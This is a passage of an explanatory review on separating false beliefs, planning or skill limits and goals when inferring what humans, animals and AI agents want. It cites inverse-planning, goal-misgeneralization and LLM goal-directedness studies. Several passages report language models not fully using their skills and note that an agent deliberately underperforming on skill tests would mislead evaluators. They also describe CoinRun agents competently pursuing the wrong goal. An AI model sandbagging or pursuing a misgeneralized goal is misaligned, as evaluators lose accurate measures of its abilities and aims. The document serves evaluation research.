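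To test the restriction, the researchers scrambled the simulated people's beliefs about the buttons. When the confusion was the same everywhere on the grid, the restriction made the estimates more accurate. When the confusion differed from square to square, the restriction only sometimes helped. The restriction also excludes some false beliefs, such as the belief that the grid wraps around. Someone who believes this expects to reappear on the far side, and no action can make that happen in one step.

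### Learning goals from misguided demonstrations

After estimating a person's internal dynamics model from tasks with known goals, the observer can hold that model fixed and infer the person's goal in a new task. Reddy and colleagues tested this in the same grid with a simulated person who mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere. This person might press "left" to reach a target on the left and move down instead. An observer who assumes the person understands the buttons will conclude that the person wanted to go down.

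The researchers inferred rewards from these misguided demonstrations, trained an agent on them, and measured its performance by the person's true rewards. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed the person knew the real dynamics, learned the wrong rewards. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the internal dynamics model that inverse soft Q-learning recovered.

They also tried estimating the rewards and the internal dynamics together, using a variant of a method by Herman and colleagues (2016). This did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first from known tasks. This may be because, as in the two-door calculation, an error in the estimated belief can go unnoticed when a matching error in the estimated reward offsets it.

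Herman and colleagues designed their original method for a different purpose. It looks for one dynamics model that explains both the person's choices and what actually happened next, by maximising

Σ [ln π(a | s) + ln T(s′ | s, a)]

The method uses the same T in both terms, which assumes that the person's beliefs match the real dynamics, so it cannot reveal a false belief. Reddy and colleagues tested a variant that removes this assumption.

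Benac and colleagues go further and treat an expert's choices as evidence about the world. If a doctor who is nearly always right chooses one treatment over another, the chosen treatment probably works better. In their experiments, learning the rewards and dynamics together worked about as well as being given the true rewards. This is consistent with the result in the grid, because their method also uses records of what followed each action, which tie the estimate to the real dynamics. But those records don't show what the doctor falsely expected. Whether a choice counts as evidence about a treatment or about the doctor's mistaken view of it therefore depends on whether the observer trusts the doctor.

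### Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested their method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, so there were nine tasks with known rewards. The players found the game hard and often crashed.

Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The researchers looked for the settings under which the players' actions would have made the most sense. Game speed mattered much more than the other six, and the players' actions best fit a game that ran slower than the real one. The players acted as if they underestimated gravity, firing the engine too late to stop the fall.

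The researchers used the inferred model to help the players. Each time a player pressed a control, the computer calculated the state the spacecraft would have reached in the slower game, then took whichever action would bring the real spacecraft closest to it. With this assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. The researchers varied whether the assisted games came before or after the unassisted ones, to avoid mistaking improvement from practice for an effect of the assistance.

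The players' ratings of the unassisted game help to rule out other explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave "I understood how to complete the task" an average of 6.42, so they probably had not mistaken the goal. They gave "My actions were carried out" 4.83, but "My intended actions were carried out" only 2.75. With assistance, the rating for "My intended actions were carried out" rose to 5.25, while the rating for "My actions were carried out" barely changed. We would expect these ratings if the controls responded to the players but did not do what they had in mind.

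The case for a false belief is incomplete. Assistance cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower spacecraft is easier for anyone to land. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, so we can't tell whether help based on some other model would have worked as well. A player who knew the true speed but reacted slowly would also fire the engine too late. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model to save effort.

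The method also handles only simple beliefs. For tasks with continuous states, the researchers used internal models with at most about seven parameters. They say larger models would need better ways to choose among those that fit equally well. The observer therefore has to guess the rough form of the mistake before estimating its size.

### Monkeys controlling a cursor

A study of monkeys had better evidence for separating false beliefs from clumsiness, because the researchers had built the controls themselves and could record every signal that operated them. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to targets through a brain-computer interface. The interface recorded activity in the motor cortex and moved the cursor according to

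xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

where xₜ is the cursor's position and velocity, uₜ is the neural activity, and the researchers chose A, B and b. The monkeys reached nearly every target, usually in under a second, but sometimes took a roundabout path.

The researchers assumed that each monkey predicted the cursor's movement with an equation of the same form but possibly different numbers. They estimated those numbers by assuming the monkey always aimed straight at the target from where it thought the cursor was. This assumption fixes the goal, similar to how Reddy and colleagues used known rewards. They then tested the estimates on trials they had not used for fitting, without giving the model the target's position.

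The mismatch between the monkeys' internal models and the real interface explained about 65% of the cursor errors (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). On many trials where the cursor took a roundabout path, the neural activity would have sent it straight to the target if the interface had worked as the monkey's internal model predicted. A monkey that had lost interest in the task would be unlikely to produce such activity.

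Golub and colleagues also checked two explanations based on limited ability. The first was that the monkeys could not produce the activity needed for some directions, but the gaps between the directions they did produce were all less than a quarter of a degree. The second was that the monkeys had a correct internal model but noisy neurons. The researchers simulated such monkeys, with noise like that in the real recordings. The simulated activity fitted the real interface better than it fitted the estimated internal model, whereas the real monkeys' activity had fitted the internal model better.

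The result depended on recording the neural activity, because internal models fitted to the cursor's movements alone could not explain the errors. Many patterns of activity move the cursor in the same way, so the movements leave out much of what the monkey was trying to do. An observer should therefore record what the agent attempts as well as what happens. In the two-door example, a record of the steering would distinguish an agent that keeps trying the stiff right door from one that heads left at once.

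In further experiments with one monkey, the researchers changed how some neurons moved the cursor. The monkey's estimated internal model gradually shifted towards the new interface, and shifted back when they restored the old one. The targets were of the same kind throughout, so the shift is hard to explain as a change of goal. Because the internal model can shift, an observer should not combine data from before and after learning. Golub and colleagues avoided this by re-estimating the model from the most recent 48 trials.

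Practice did not fully remove the mismatch. It held steady while the monkeys used the familiar interface well, and some of it remained after adaptation to the new one. An observer therefore cannot rule out a false belief about dynamics just because the agent has had plenty of feedback.

### Telling a false dynamics belief from another goal

In both studies, the researchers already knew the goal. An observer who does not know it can start by assigning the agent several goals and comparing its errors. A person who confuses left with right will go right when the target is on the left and left when it is on the right, whereas a person who secretly prefers one corner will drift towards that corner wherever the target is.

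The agent's corrections can also help reveal a false belief about dynamics. Such a belief leads to results the agent didn't expect, and an agent that can see those results will often try to undo them. The simulated person who ignored inertia kept turning back towards the target, whereas someone who had wanted to be on the far side of it would have stayed there. A lack of corrections is less informative, because the agent may not have noticed the result or may not know how to change it.

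The experimenter can also change the world so that the suspected false belief becomes true. Suppose the experimenter reverses the steering in the two-door example and tells the agent that steering left now leads to the right door. An agent that already believed this keeps steering left and now reaches the apple. An agent that wants the banana, or thinks the apple is on the left, changes its steering and still goes to the left door. An agent that cannot open the right door tries it, fails and also ends up at the left door. Only the agent that had the false belief about steering starts opening the right door.

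If the experimenter says only "I have reversed the steering", an agent that already believed the steering was reversed may conclude that it is now normal. It will then steer right, reach the left door, and look like the others.

The assistance in *Lunar Lander* similarly makes the spacecraft move as the inferred model predicts. If a person were deliberately flying somewhere other than the flags, this assistance would help them get there.

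### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Researchers who study animals often cannot be sure of the rewards, because they do not know how much effort an animal will spend on food. Xaq Pitkow and colleagues developed inverse rational control, which estimates an animal's beliefs and rewards together. It assumes that the animal chooses the best action according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) describes such behaviour as "rational but not optimal".

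*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) makes the problem manageable by assuming that an animal understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about certain numbers. The paper applies this approach to a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appeared in the boxes and disappeared at random, and coloured lights gave unreliable hints about whether it was there. Walking and pressing a button to open a box each reduced the animal's reward. The animal misjudged how the boxes worked. For example, it expected food to appear in one of them at a rate of 0.2 per time step, when the true rate was 0.15.

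From 5,000 time steps, the method estimated the animal's beliefs about the boxes and the costs it assigned to its actions. The estimates were close, but they overstated both the animal's optimism about finding food and the cost it assigned to pressing the button. The first error should have led to more button presses, but the second offset it. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with these slightly wrong beliefs and costs, it behaved almost exactly like the original.

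Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the error. That is plausible here, because the belief and the cost do not affect behaviour in exactly the same way. The lights change what the animal believes from moment to moment, while the cost of pressing stays the same.

Kwon and colleagues extended the approach to continuous movement, in a task where an agent steers towards a "firefly" that appears briefly and then vanishes. They first trained a neural network to act well under a range of possible beliefs and rewards, then searched for the combination that best explained a particular agent's behaviour. They accurately recovered the agent's beliefs and rewards from 500 attempts to catch fireflies. Both this agent and the one in the foraging task were simulations that followed the assumed model of rational behaviour. The results therefore show that the methods work when that model holds, but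 they don't show that it holds for real animals.

### Mistaken expectations, forgetting and noise

People also make errors in the firefly task, which could come from a false belief or a capability limit. In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration*, Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018) asked people to steer through a virtual environment to a remembered target. Participants had to use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far they had gone, and they tended to travel too far.

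One explanation is that people forget part of the distance they have covered. Another is that they expect to be moving slowly, and so underestimate their speed. Either would make them think they still had some way to go. The researchers found that the mistaken expectation explained the errors better than forgetting did. An observer can tell these explanations apart by having people cover the same distance more slowly. This gives them more time to forget, but people who expect to move slowly should not underestimate their speed any more than before.

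Changing the controls gives further evidence. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, people steered with a joystick that sometimes controlled their velocity and sometimes their acceleration. They did not adapt fully to the changes, and a biased estimate of how the joystick currently worked explained their errors well. They made these errors even though they could sense their own movement throughout.

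Not all steering errors come from false beliefs. *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* describes people who had to keep track of where they were while walking along winding paths in virtual reality. The analysis separated forgetting and consistent misjudgements of movement from random noise. Noise that built up along the way was the main source of error, and an increase in it accounted for most of the decline in older people. This is compatible with a mistaken expectation about speed, because expecting slow movement makes people go too far on average, while noise makes them miss by a different amount each time. An observer should therefore look at the average error and the spread separately before deciding how much a false belief explains.

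### Letting the tester set the goals

If the tester can give an agent any goal, they can measure its beliefs about its actions much more directly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's choices under suitable goals reveal the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The procedure requires no access to the agent's internals.

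Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a robot thinks it is that one pull will open a sticky drawer. The tester offers the robot two ways to succeed:

- press a red button, then pull the drawer ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then pull it ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot closes the drawer after each success. It cannot influence how many pulls succeed, so it should choose whichever outcome it thinks is more likely. Its first button press shows its choice, so the tester does not need to watch the pulls.

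The tester repeats the question with increasing values of k. A robot that believes each pull has a 70% chance of success gives a 65% probability to more than six openings, so it presses blue when k is 6. When k is 7, it gives a 62% probability to at most seven openings, so it presses red. The robot switches at 7 out of 10, so the tester estimates that it believes the chance is 0.7. The tester can reconstruct the robot's whole dynamics model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

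The accuracy depends on how competent the agent is and how long its goals can be. Richens and colleagues define the failure rate δ by comparing the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability P, this agent achieves it with a probability of at least (1 − δ)P. The goal depth n is the largest number of steps in a goal for which this holds. For a true transition probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

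√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten pulls require a depth of 21, because each pull takes two steps, returning to the drawer and getting a particular result, and the button press adds one more. For a perfect agent and a p of 0.7, the error is at most 0.14. Halving this bound would take about four times the depth. An agent that fails up to 90% of the time by this measure gives the same bound at a depth of 201, so a longer goal can make up for a high failure rate.

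In this form, the theorem recovers the real dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. A robot with a seriously false belief would violate this assumption. If it thought each pull had a 30% chance when the true chance was 70%, it would switch to red at k = 3, betting on an outcome with a real probability of about 1% when the alternative had a probability of 99%.

To find false beliefs, the tester must instead assume that the agent chooses well according to its own model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound. The agent can plan imperfectly, because δ now allows for choices that fall short by its own standards. The tester can compare the recovered model with the real dynamics, and a difference larger than the bound indicates a false belief, provided the agent is as consistent as the tester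 assumed.

Their experiments illustrate this with a simpler version of the procedure. They trained simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, giving some agents much more experience than others. Each agent planned with a dynamics model it had learned. The table gives the average difference between the recovered probabilities and the real ones.

| Agent's experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 600 |
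|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals halved the error in the estimates for the experienced agents but hardly reduced it for the inexperienced ones. The agents acted on their own models, so longer goals could only bring the estimates closer to what the agents believed. Most of the error that remained for the inexperienced agents came from their own false beliefs. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence, but the average errors still fell roughly as the theorem predicts as the goals got longer.

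The procedure requires goals that take several steps to achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action. It only needs to know which action is more likely to work, and that ranking is compatible with any probability for a particular result.

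The procedure also suits some agents better than others. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and always responds to the same situation and goal in the same way. The agent must also genuinely adopt each goal, including odd ones such as opening a drawer at most seven times. This is easier with software that takes a goal as an input than with a person or a monkey. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may underestimate what an agent knows about the effects of its actions if the agent plans badly over long sequences.

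## Testing for limits of planning and skill

An agent can want what the observer thinks it wants, understand its situation and know what its actions do, yet still do badly because it cannot plan far enough ahead or carry out its plan. Its behaviour may then look like that of an agent that wants something else, or one that could do better but does not try. An observer can often tell these cases apart by making the task harder or easier while keeping the rewards the same.

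*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze with an orange star and a blue star. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. When the route to the orange star takes more searching to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star has not become longer. If the agent planned perfectly, no reward function could explain both choices. The softmax rule cannot explain the switch either, because under it the probability of an action depends on the action's value, not on how hard that value is to work out.

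Suppose an observer has seen this agent only in the harder maze, where it chose the blue star. The agent may be unable to find the route to the orange star, it may think the search is not worth the effort, or it may prefer blue. Two tests are enough to distinguish these explanations. In one, the experimenter simplifies the maze without changing the distances. In the other, the experimenter keeps the maze the same and makes both stars worth ten times as much.

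| Explanation | Simpler maze | Ten times the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot find the route | orange | blue |
| Thinks the search is not worth the effort | orange | orange |
| Prefers blue | blue | blue |

The predictions for the second test assume that the larger reward justifies the search and that extra effort does not help an agent that cannot find the route. The second assumption is often false for people, who can usually search a little further if they try harder.

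### Failed plans that still reveal a goal

An agent with a limited search can fail in ways that show what it was after. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches for a while, acts on a partial plan, and then searches again from wherever it ends up. During a search, it picks the next position s to examine with a probability proportional to

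exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / τ)

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and τ sets how random the search is. The agent examines a random number of positions before acting, 38 on average under the researchers' usual settings. When the search stops, the agent heads for the last position it picked. It searches again when it arrives, or earlier if something happens that was not in the plan.

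To infer the goal, the observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. For each new action, the observer extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action.

The researchers tried this on a game in which an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and because it didn't, it never reaches the gem. An agent that planned the whole route would have no good reason to open that door, whichever gem it wanted, but an agent that looks only a short way ahead would open it if it wanted the blue gem. The method therefore infers that the agent wants the blue gem as soon as the agent makes this mistake.

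Eight people watched ten such paths, six of them with detours or failures, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The method's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that plans the whole route and adds softmax noise. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. The softmax model still favoured a gem the agent had walked away from, because it assumes that an agent is fairly likely to undo earlier moves at random.

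Eight people is a small sample, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on paths made by five human players. Three quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the player's true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in a game with five possible goals. Misjudging an agent's capability can make the method less accurate. In the gem game, accuracy was 73% for simulated agents that searched as much as the method assumed, but 53% for agents that examined only about 8 positions at a time. The researchers attribute part of the drop to how randomly such agents behave.

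### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake to this model. At each step, the agent has a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one, as when someone trying to spell "pear" spells "paer". It also has a small chance of doing something it did not plan, such as dropping a block.

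How long a mistake lasts can help show what kind it is. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house probably made a slip, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably failed to plan. The researchers designed their test cases with this in mind, making 16 animations of the gem game and 16 of a game in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. They analysed the judgements of 18 people for the gem game and 27 for the block game. The full model's inferences about the goal correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86 respectively.

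The researchers then removed one kind of mistake at a time from the model. In the gem game, removing either planning mistakes or slips made the model do much worse on paths that contained that kind of mistake. In the spelling game, people watching an agent stack "paer" concluded that it wanted "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". But this model did surprisingly well on the spelling game's planning mistakes. The researchers think this is because the agent needed only one or two moves to recover, so action noise could account for the mistakes.

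An observer can therefore infer the goal well and still explain the mistake wrongly. The human observers had the same difficulty. When Alanqary and colleagues asked people about animations containing a mistake, 81% noticed one in the gem game and 70% in the spelling game. But people correctly identified slips only 20% of the time, despite being good at inferring the goal.

The spelling game also shows how to tell an agent's mistake from a goal missing from the observer's candidate set. An observer who sees "paer" could add it to the set as a sixth word. An agent that wanted to spell "paer" would stop there, whereas one that had misspelled "pear" would rearrange the blocks once it noticed the mistake.

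### Estimating how far an agent plans

The models so far used search settings that the researchers chose or tuned for all agents together. Jacob and colleagues instead estimate a separate planning budget for each agent or group of agents, along with the reward. If d is the amount of planning an agent does before acting, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ P(d) × P(a | s, R, d)

The sum runs over possible budgets. The observer looks for the reward function R and the budget probabilities P(d) that make the recorded actions most likely. Many planners improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point, so one long run also gives the answers for all smaller budgets. This is faster than running the planner separately for each budget.

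The first test of this method used simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly, while a softmax model's fitted noise did not differ significantly between the agents. The method also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new positions, compared with 20% for the softmax model and 16% for a model that always looked 20 moves ahead. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the estimated rewards, so even a nearly perfect estimate of an agent's planning limit does not guarantee a good estimate of its goal.

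They then studied people playing a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker names the colour. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better match for "purple". The budget here is the number of rounds of such reasoning. The method inferred that the least successful players were always literal and that better players sometimes reasoned about the listener. However, it predicted the intended colour 84.0% of the time when fitted by player skill, compared with 83.9% for the softmax model. This difference is so small that the data give little reason to prefer the planning explanation.

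Chess provides better evidence, because the players presumably share the goal of winning and the researchers knew how long each player had to think. The planning budget was the number of positions that a standard chess search examined before choosing a move. The estimated budget rose with the player's rating and with the time available, as it should if it measures planning. Estimating the budget instead of fixing it increased the share of moves predicted correctly only slightly, from 43.6% to about 44.2%.

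The estimated budget also rose with the opponent's rating. A player does not become more capable by facing someone stronger, so the increase probably reflects greater effort. An estimated budget shows how much planning an agent seems to have done, which may be less than it could have done. To find the limit, the observer needs to raise the stakes or the available time until the estimate stops rising.

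### Wrong rules and slips in algebra

A student who gets an equation wrong may have misunderstood a rule, made a slip in arithmetic or lost track of the solution. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, separate these by treating each line of a student's working as an action. Their model has six parameters. Four concern wrong rules:

- moving a term across the equals sign without changing its sign
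- multiplying by a coefficient instead of dividing by it
- multiplying only the first term in a bracket
- combining unlike terms, such as a number and a multiple of x

The fifth parameter is the probability of getting a calculation right. The sixth is β, which here measures how reliably the student chooses steps that lead efficiently to the solution.

A student who turns 3(2 + 5x) into 6 + 5x has probably applied a wrong rule for brackets, while one who turns −3 + 5 + x into −2 + x has made a mistake in arithmetic, as Rafferty and colleagues explain. A single line can be ambiguous, but a wrong rule produces the same kind of error each time the student applies it, whereas an arithmetic slip can occur in any calculation. The model in *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* (2020) therefore combines evidence from many equations to estimate how often the student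 makes each error and how certain each estimate is. The paper presents this as an advantage over the many educational systems that check only whether an answer or step is correct.

In this report's terms, a student who uses a wrong rule has a false belief about what an action does, because they think the step keeps the equation true. An arithmetic slip is a capability limit. Both give wrong answers, but explaining the correct rule should help only with the false belief.

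Rafferty and colleagues tested their model's diagnoses by using them to choose what to teach people. They recruited 200 adults, of whom 164 finished the study. Each participant solved 24 equations, then had a lesson and practice on one skill, and later solved another 24. Some studied the skill that the model rated as their weakest, while others studied a skill chosen at random. Both groups improved, but those who studied their weakest skill did not improve reliably more than the others.

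The diagnoses may still have been right. The researchers had expected that people who struggle with one skill might struggle with several, so a lesson on any of them would help. A randomly chosen lesson could also happen to cover a weak skill. When the researchers compared participants by what they had studied, those who worked on a skill far from mastery improved reliably more than those who worked on one they had nearly mastered. The estimates therefore identified real weaknesses, although choosing the weakest skill brought no clear benefit.

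A student who gives up before reaching a solution or keeps choosing unhelpful steps gets a low β. Rafferty and colleagues offered no lesson for a low β, though they thought raising it might take a mixture of teaching and motivation. Their model can separate poor planning from a wrong rule, but it cannot show whether the student could have planned better.

### Measuring skills separately

To judge whether an agent is trying, an observer needs to know what it could achieve with full effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this by testing each skill that a task needs on its own, then predicting how well the agent would do if it used all of those skills fully. They define goal-directedness as

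GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

"Actual" is the agent's average score on the whole task, "random" is the average score from acting at random, and "predicted" is the average score expected if the agent fully uses its skills. A GD of 1 means the agent used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A GD above 1 means the observer underestimated its skills.

For example, suppose random choices score 10, an agent scores 14, and the score predicted from its separate skills is 18. Its goal-directedness is (14 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.5. Another agent also scores 14, but its skills are weaker and its predicted score is only 14, so its goal-directedness is 1. Both agents did equally well, but only the first scored below what its skills allowed.

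The researchers asked language models to build towers from simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them with a noisy instrument.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and execute:** build those two towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears.
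- **Combined:** do the same without being told the heights.

The separate skills were estimating a block's height, listing possible arrangements, working out how high the towers in an arrangement would be, choosing the best arrangement and building it.

For the first task, the predicted score is the average over 10,000 simulations. Each simulation estimates each block's height by adding to its true height an error drawn at random from those the model made when it only had to estimate a height. It then picks the two blocks with the highest estimates and adds up their true heights. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm high and the errors are −1.5, +0.2 and +0.6. The estimates are 7.5, 8.2 and 7.6, so the simulation picks the second and third blocks and scores 15. The best possible score is 17.

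The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most did not use their skills fully, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

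The clearest sign of unused skill was that every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built a worse tower than it could have. The longer text of the larger task did not explain the drop. Nor were fewer measurements enough, since most models did not arrange the blocks optimally.

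In the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when urged to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer did not matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its predicted score. Encouragement should not have helped if limited capability were the only cause, so at least part of the shortfall was probably due to a lack of effort.

A low score can have causes other than lack of effort. An agent may have each of the necessary skills but be unable to combine them. Everitt and colleagues looked through the records and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, which counts against this explanation but does not rule out trouble with the details. An agent may also have misread the task. In three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a nudge before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. Or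 the agent may have another goal, such as giving a short answer or finishing promptly, both of which training often rewards. Either goal would make it less likely to take extra measurements.

The observer can narrow down the cause by supplying one part of the solution at a time. If a model builds the best tower once it has accurate heights, it can combine the remaining skills, and the problem is in measuring. If it still builds a poor tower, insufficient measuring cannot be the whole explanation.

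A high score can also mislead, because the separate tests measure skill only if the agent tries hard at them. An agent that makes little effort or deliberately underperforms in every test will seem to have weak skills and use them fully.

### A moved coin

In the tower tasks, the researchers compared a whole task with its parts. An observer can also change different features of the same task and see whether the agent loses its skill or uses it to pursue the wrong goal. An early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

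Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents usually ignored it and went skilfully to the end of the level. When they changed the picture's contrast instead, the agents could no longer play competently. The researchers call this loss of competence a failure of capability. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent competently pursues the wrong thing.

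Counting coins alone could hide the second failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

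"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines goal misgeneralization by two conditions: the agent gets a low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it has none. These conditions separate a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, but an agent that wants to reach a coin and is wrong about where it is could also meet both. The paper suggests that an agent trained with the coin always in the same place might not recognise it elsewhere.

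The simplest form of this explanation, that the agent merely expected the coin to be at the end, is doubtful. Such an agent should change course when it sees the coin somewhere else, or go back after finding nothing at the end. *CoinRun* describes a situation in which an agent trained by a different method went back for the coin but the standard agent stayed stuck.

A false belief that doesn't change with evidence is harder to rule out. The agents were neural networks without memory, so each action depended only on what was currently on the screen, and they could not carry an expectation through a level and revise it later. Any belief about the coin would have to be a fixed assumption, built in by training, that the coin is always at the end. On these levels, an agent with this assumption would behave the same way as an agent that just wants to go right, whatever they saw.

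Training on more varied levels does not show whether the agent's goal or its beliefs were at fault either. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level could find them anywhere. Such training could have changed what the agents pursued or corrected an assumption about where coins are. A better test would check whether the original agent registers a coin in a new place, for example by looking for the coin's position in the network's internal activity. If the agent registers the coin and runs past it, a mistake about its location is a much less plausible explanation.

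The same ambiguity affects another of their experiments, in which agents had to collect keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest they opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They may have come to value keys for their own sake, or they may have continued to act as if keys were scarce.

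### Systematic and erratic errors

The agent in CoinRun fails in the same way again and again, whereas other agents fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by giving a language model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but all from variance, because its average answer is 10. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions,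 they use a similar split based on the probabilities of the answers.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Such questions also tend to be harder, so they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

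Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right target before they learned to approach it reliably.

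Hägele and colleagues take all this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with a known correct result, and they acknowledge that bias is harder to measure when the goal is open-ended or hidden.

High error-incoherence is a reason to suspect that a misfit comes from noise in planning or execution. But the measure combines failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an early instruction during a long task, fail to look up something it needs to know, or balance conflicting instructions differently on each attempt. All of these can produce inconsistent results, but only the last concerns the model's goals.

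An observer could test whether the model lost track of an instruction by repeating it just before the critical step, and whether the model failed to check a fact by prompting it to do so. If neither helps, conflicting aims become a more likely explanation. Repeating an instruction also emphasises it, which might change how the model weighs it, so an improvement would not prove that the model had lost track of the instruction.

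Low incoherence does not show that an agent has the wrong goal either. Hägele and colleagues describe errors dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but false beliefs and stable capability limits can also cause consistent errors. A student who believes that only the first term in a bracket gets multiplied will make the same mistake every time. A chess player who never looks more than two moves ahead will keep falling into the same three-move trap, even though they want to win and know all the rules.

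An observer can expose a limit on planning by varying how far ahead a player must look. A player who can look only two moves ahead should avoid traps that take two moves and fall into many different traps that take three. A player who wanted to lose would have no reason to avoid the two-move traps.

### When saving effort looks like a false belief

Some capability limits are hard to distinguish from false beliefs because agents often plan with a simplified picture of the world. When overtaking on a motorway, a driver must consider the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but can usually ignore one parked at the roadside. A driver who knows about the parked car but leaves it out of the plan will act the same as one who thinks it is not there.

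In the driving model of Banerjee and colleagues, described earlier, each object a driver includes in the plan subtracts 1 from the plan's value to account for mental effort. If thinking about a patch of ice would improve the driver's expected result by only 0.5, the driver does better to leave it out. If the experimenter then makes every reward and penalty ten times as large, including the ice improves the expected result by 5 and still subtracts only 1 for effort. A driver who was saving effort should then start to avoid the ice, while a driver who believes the road is clear has no reason to change.

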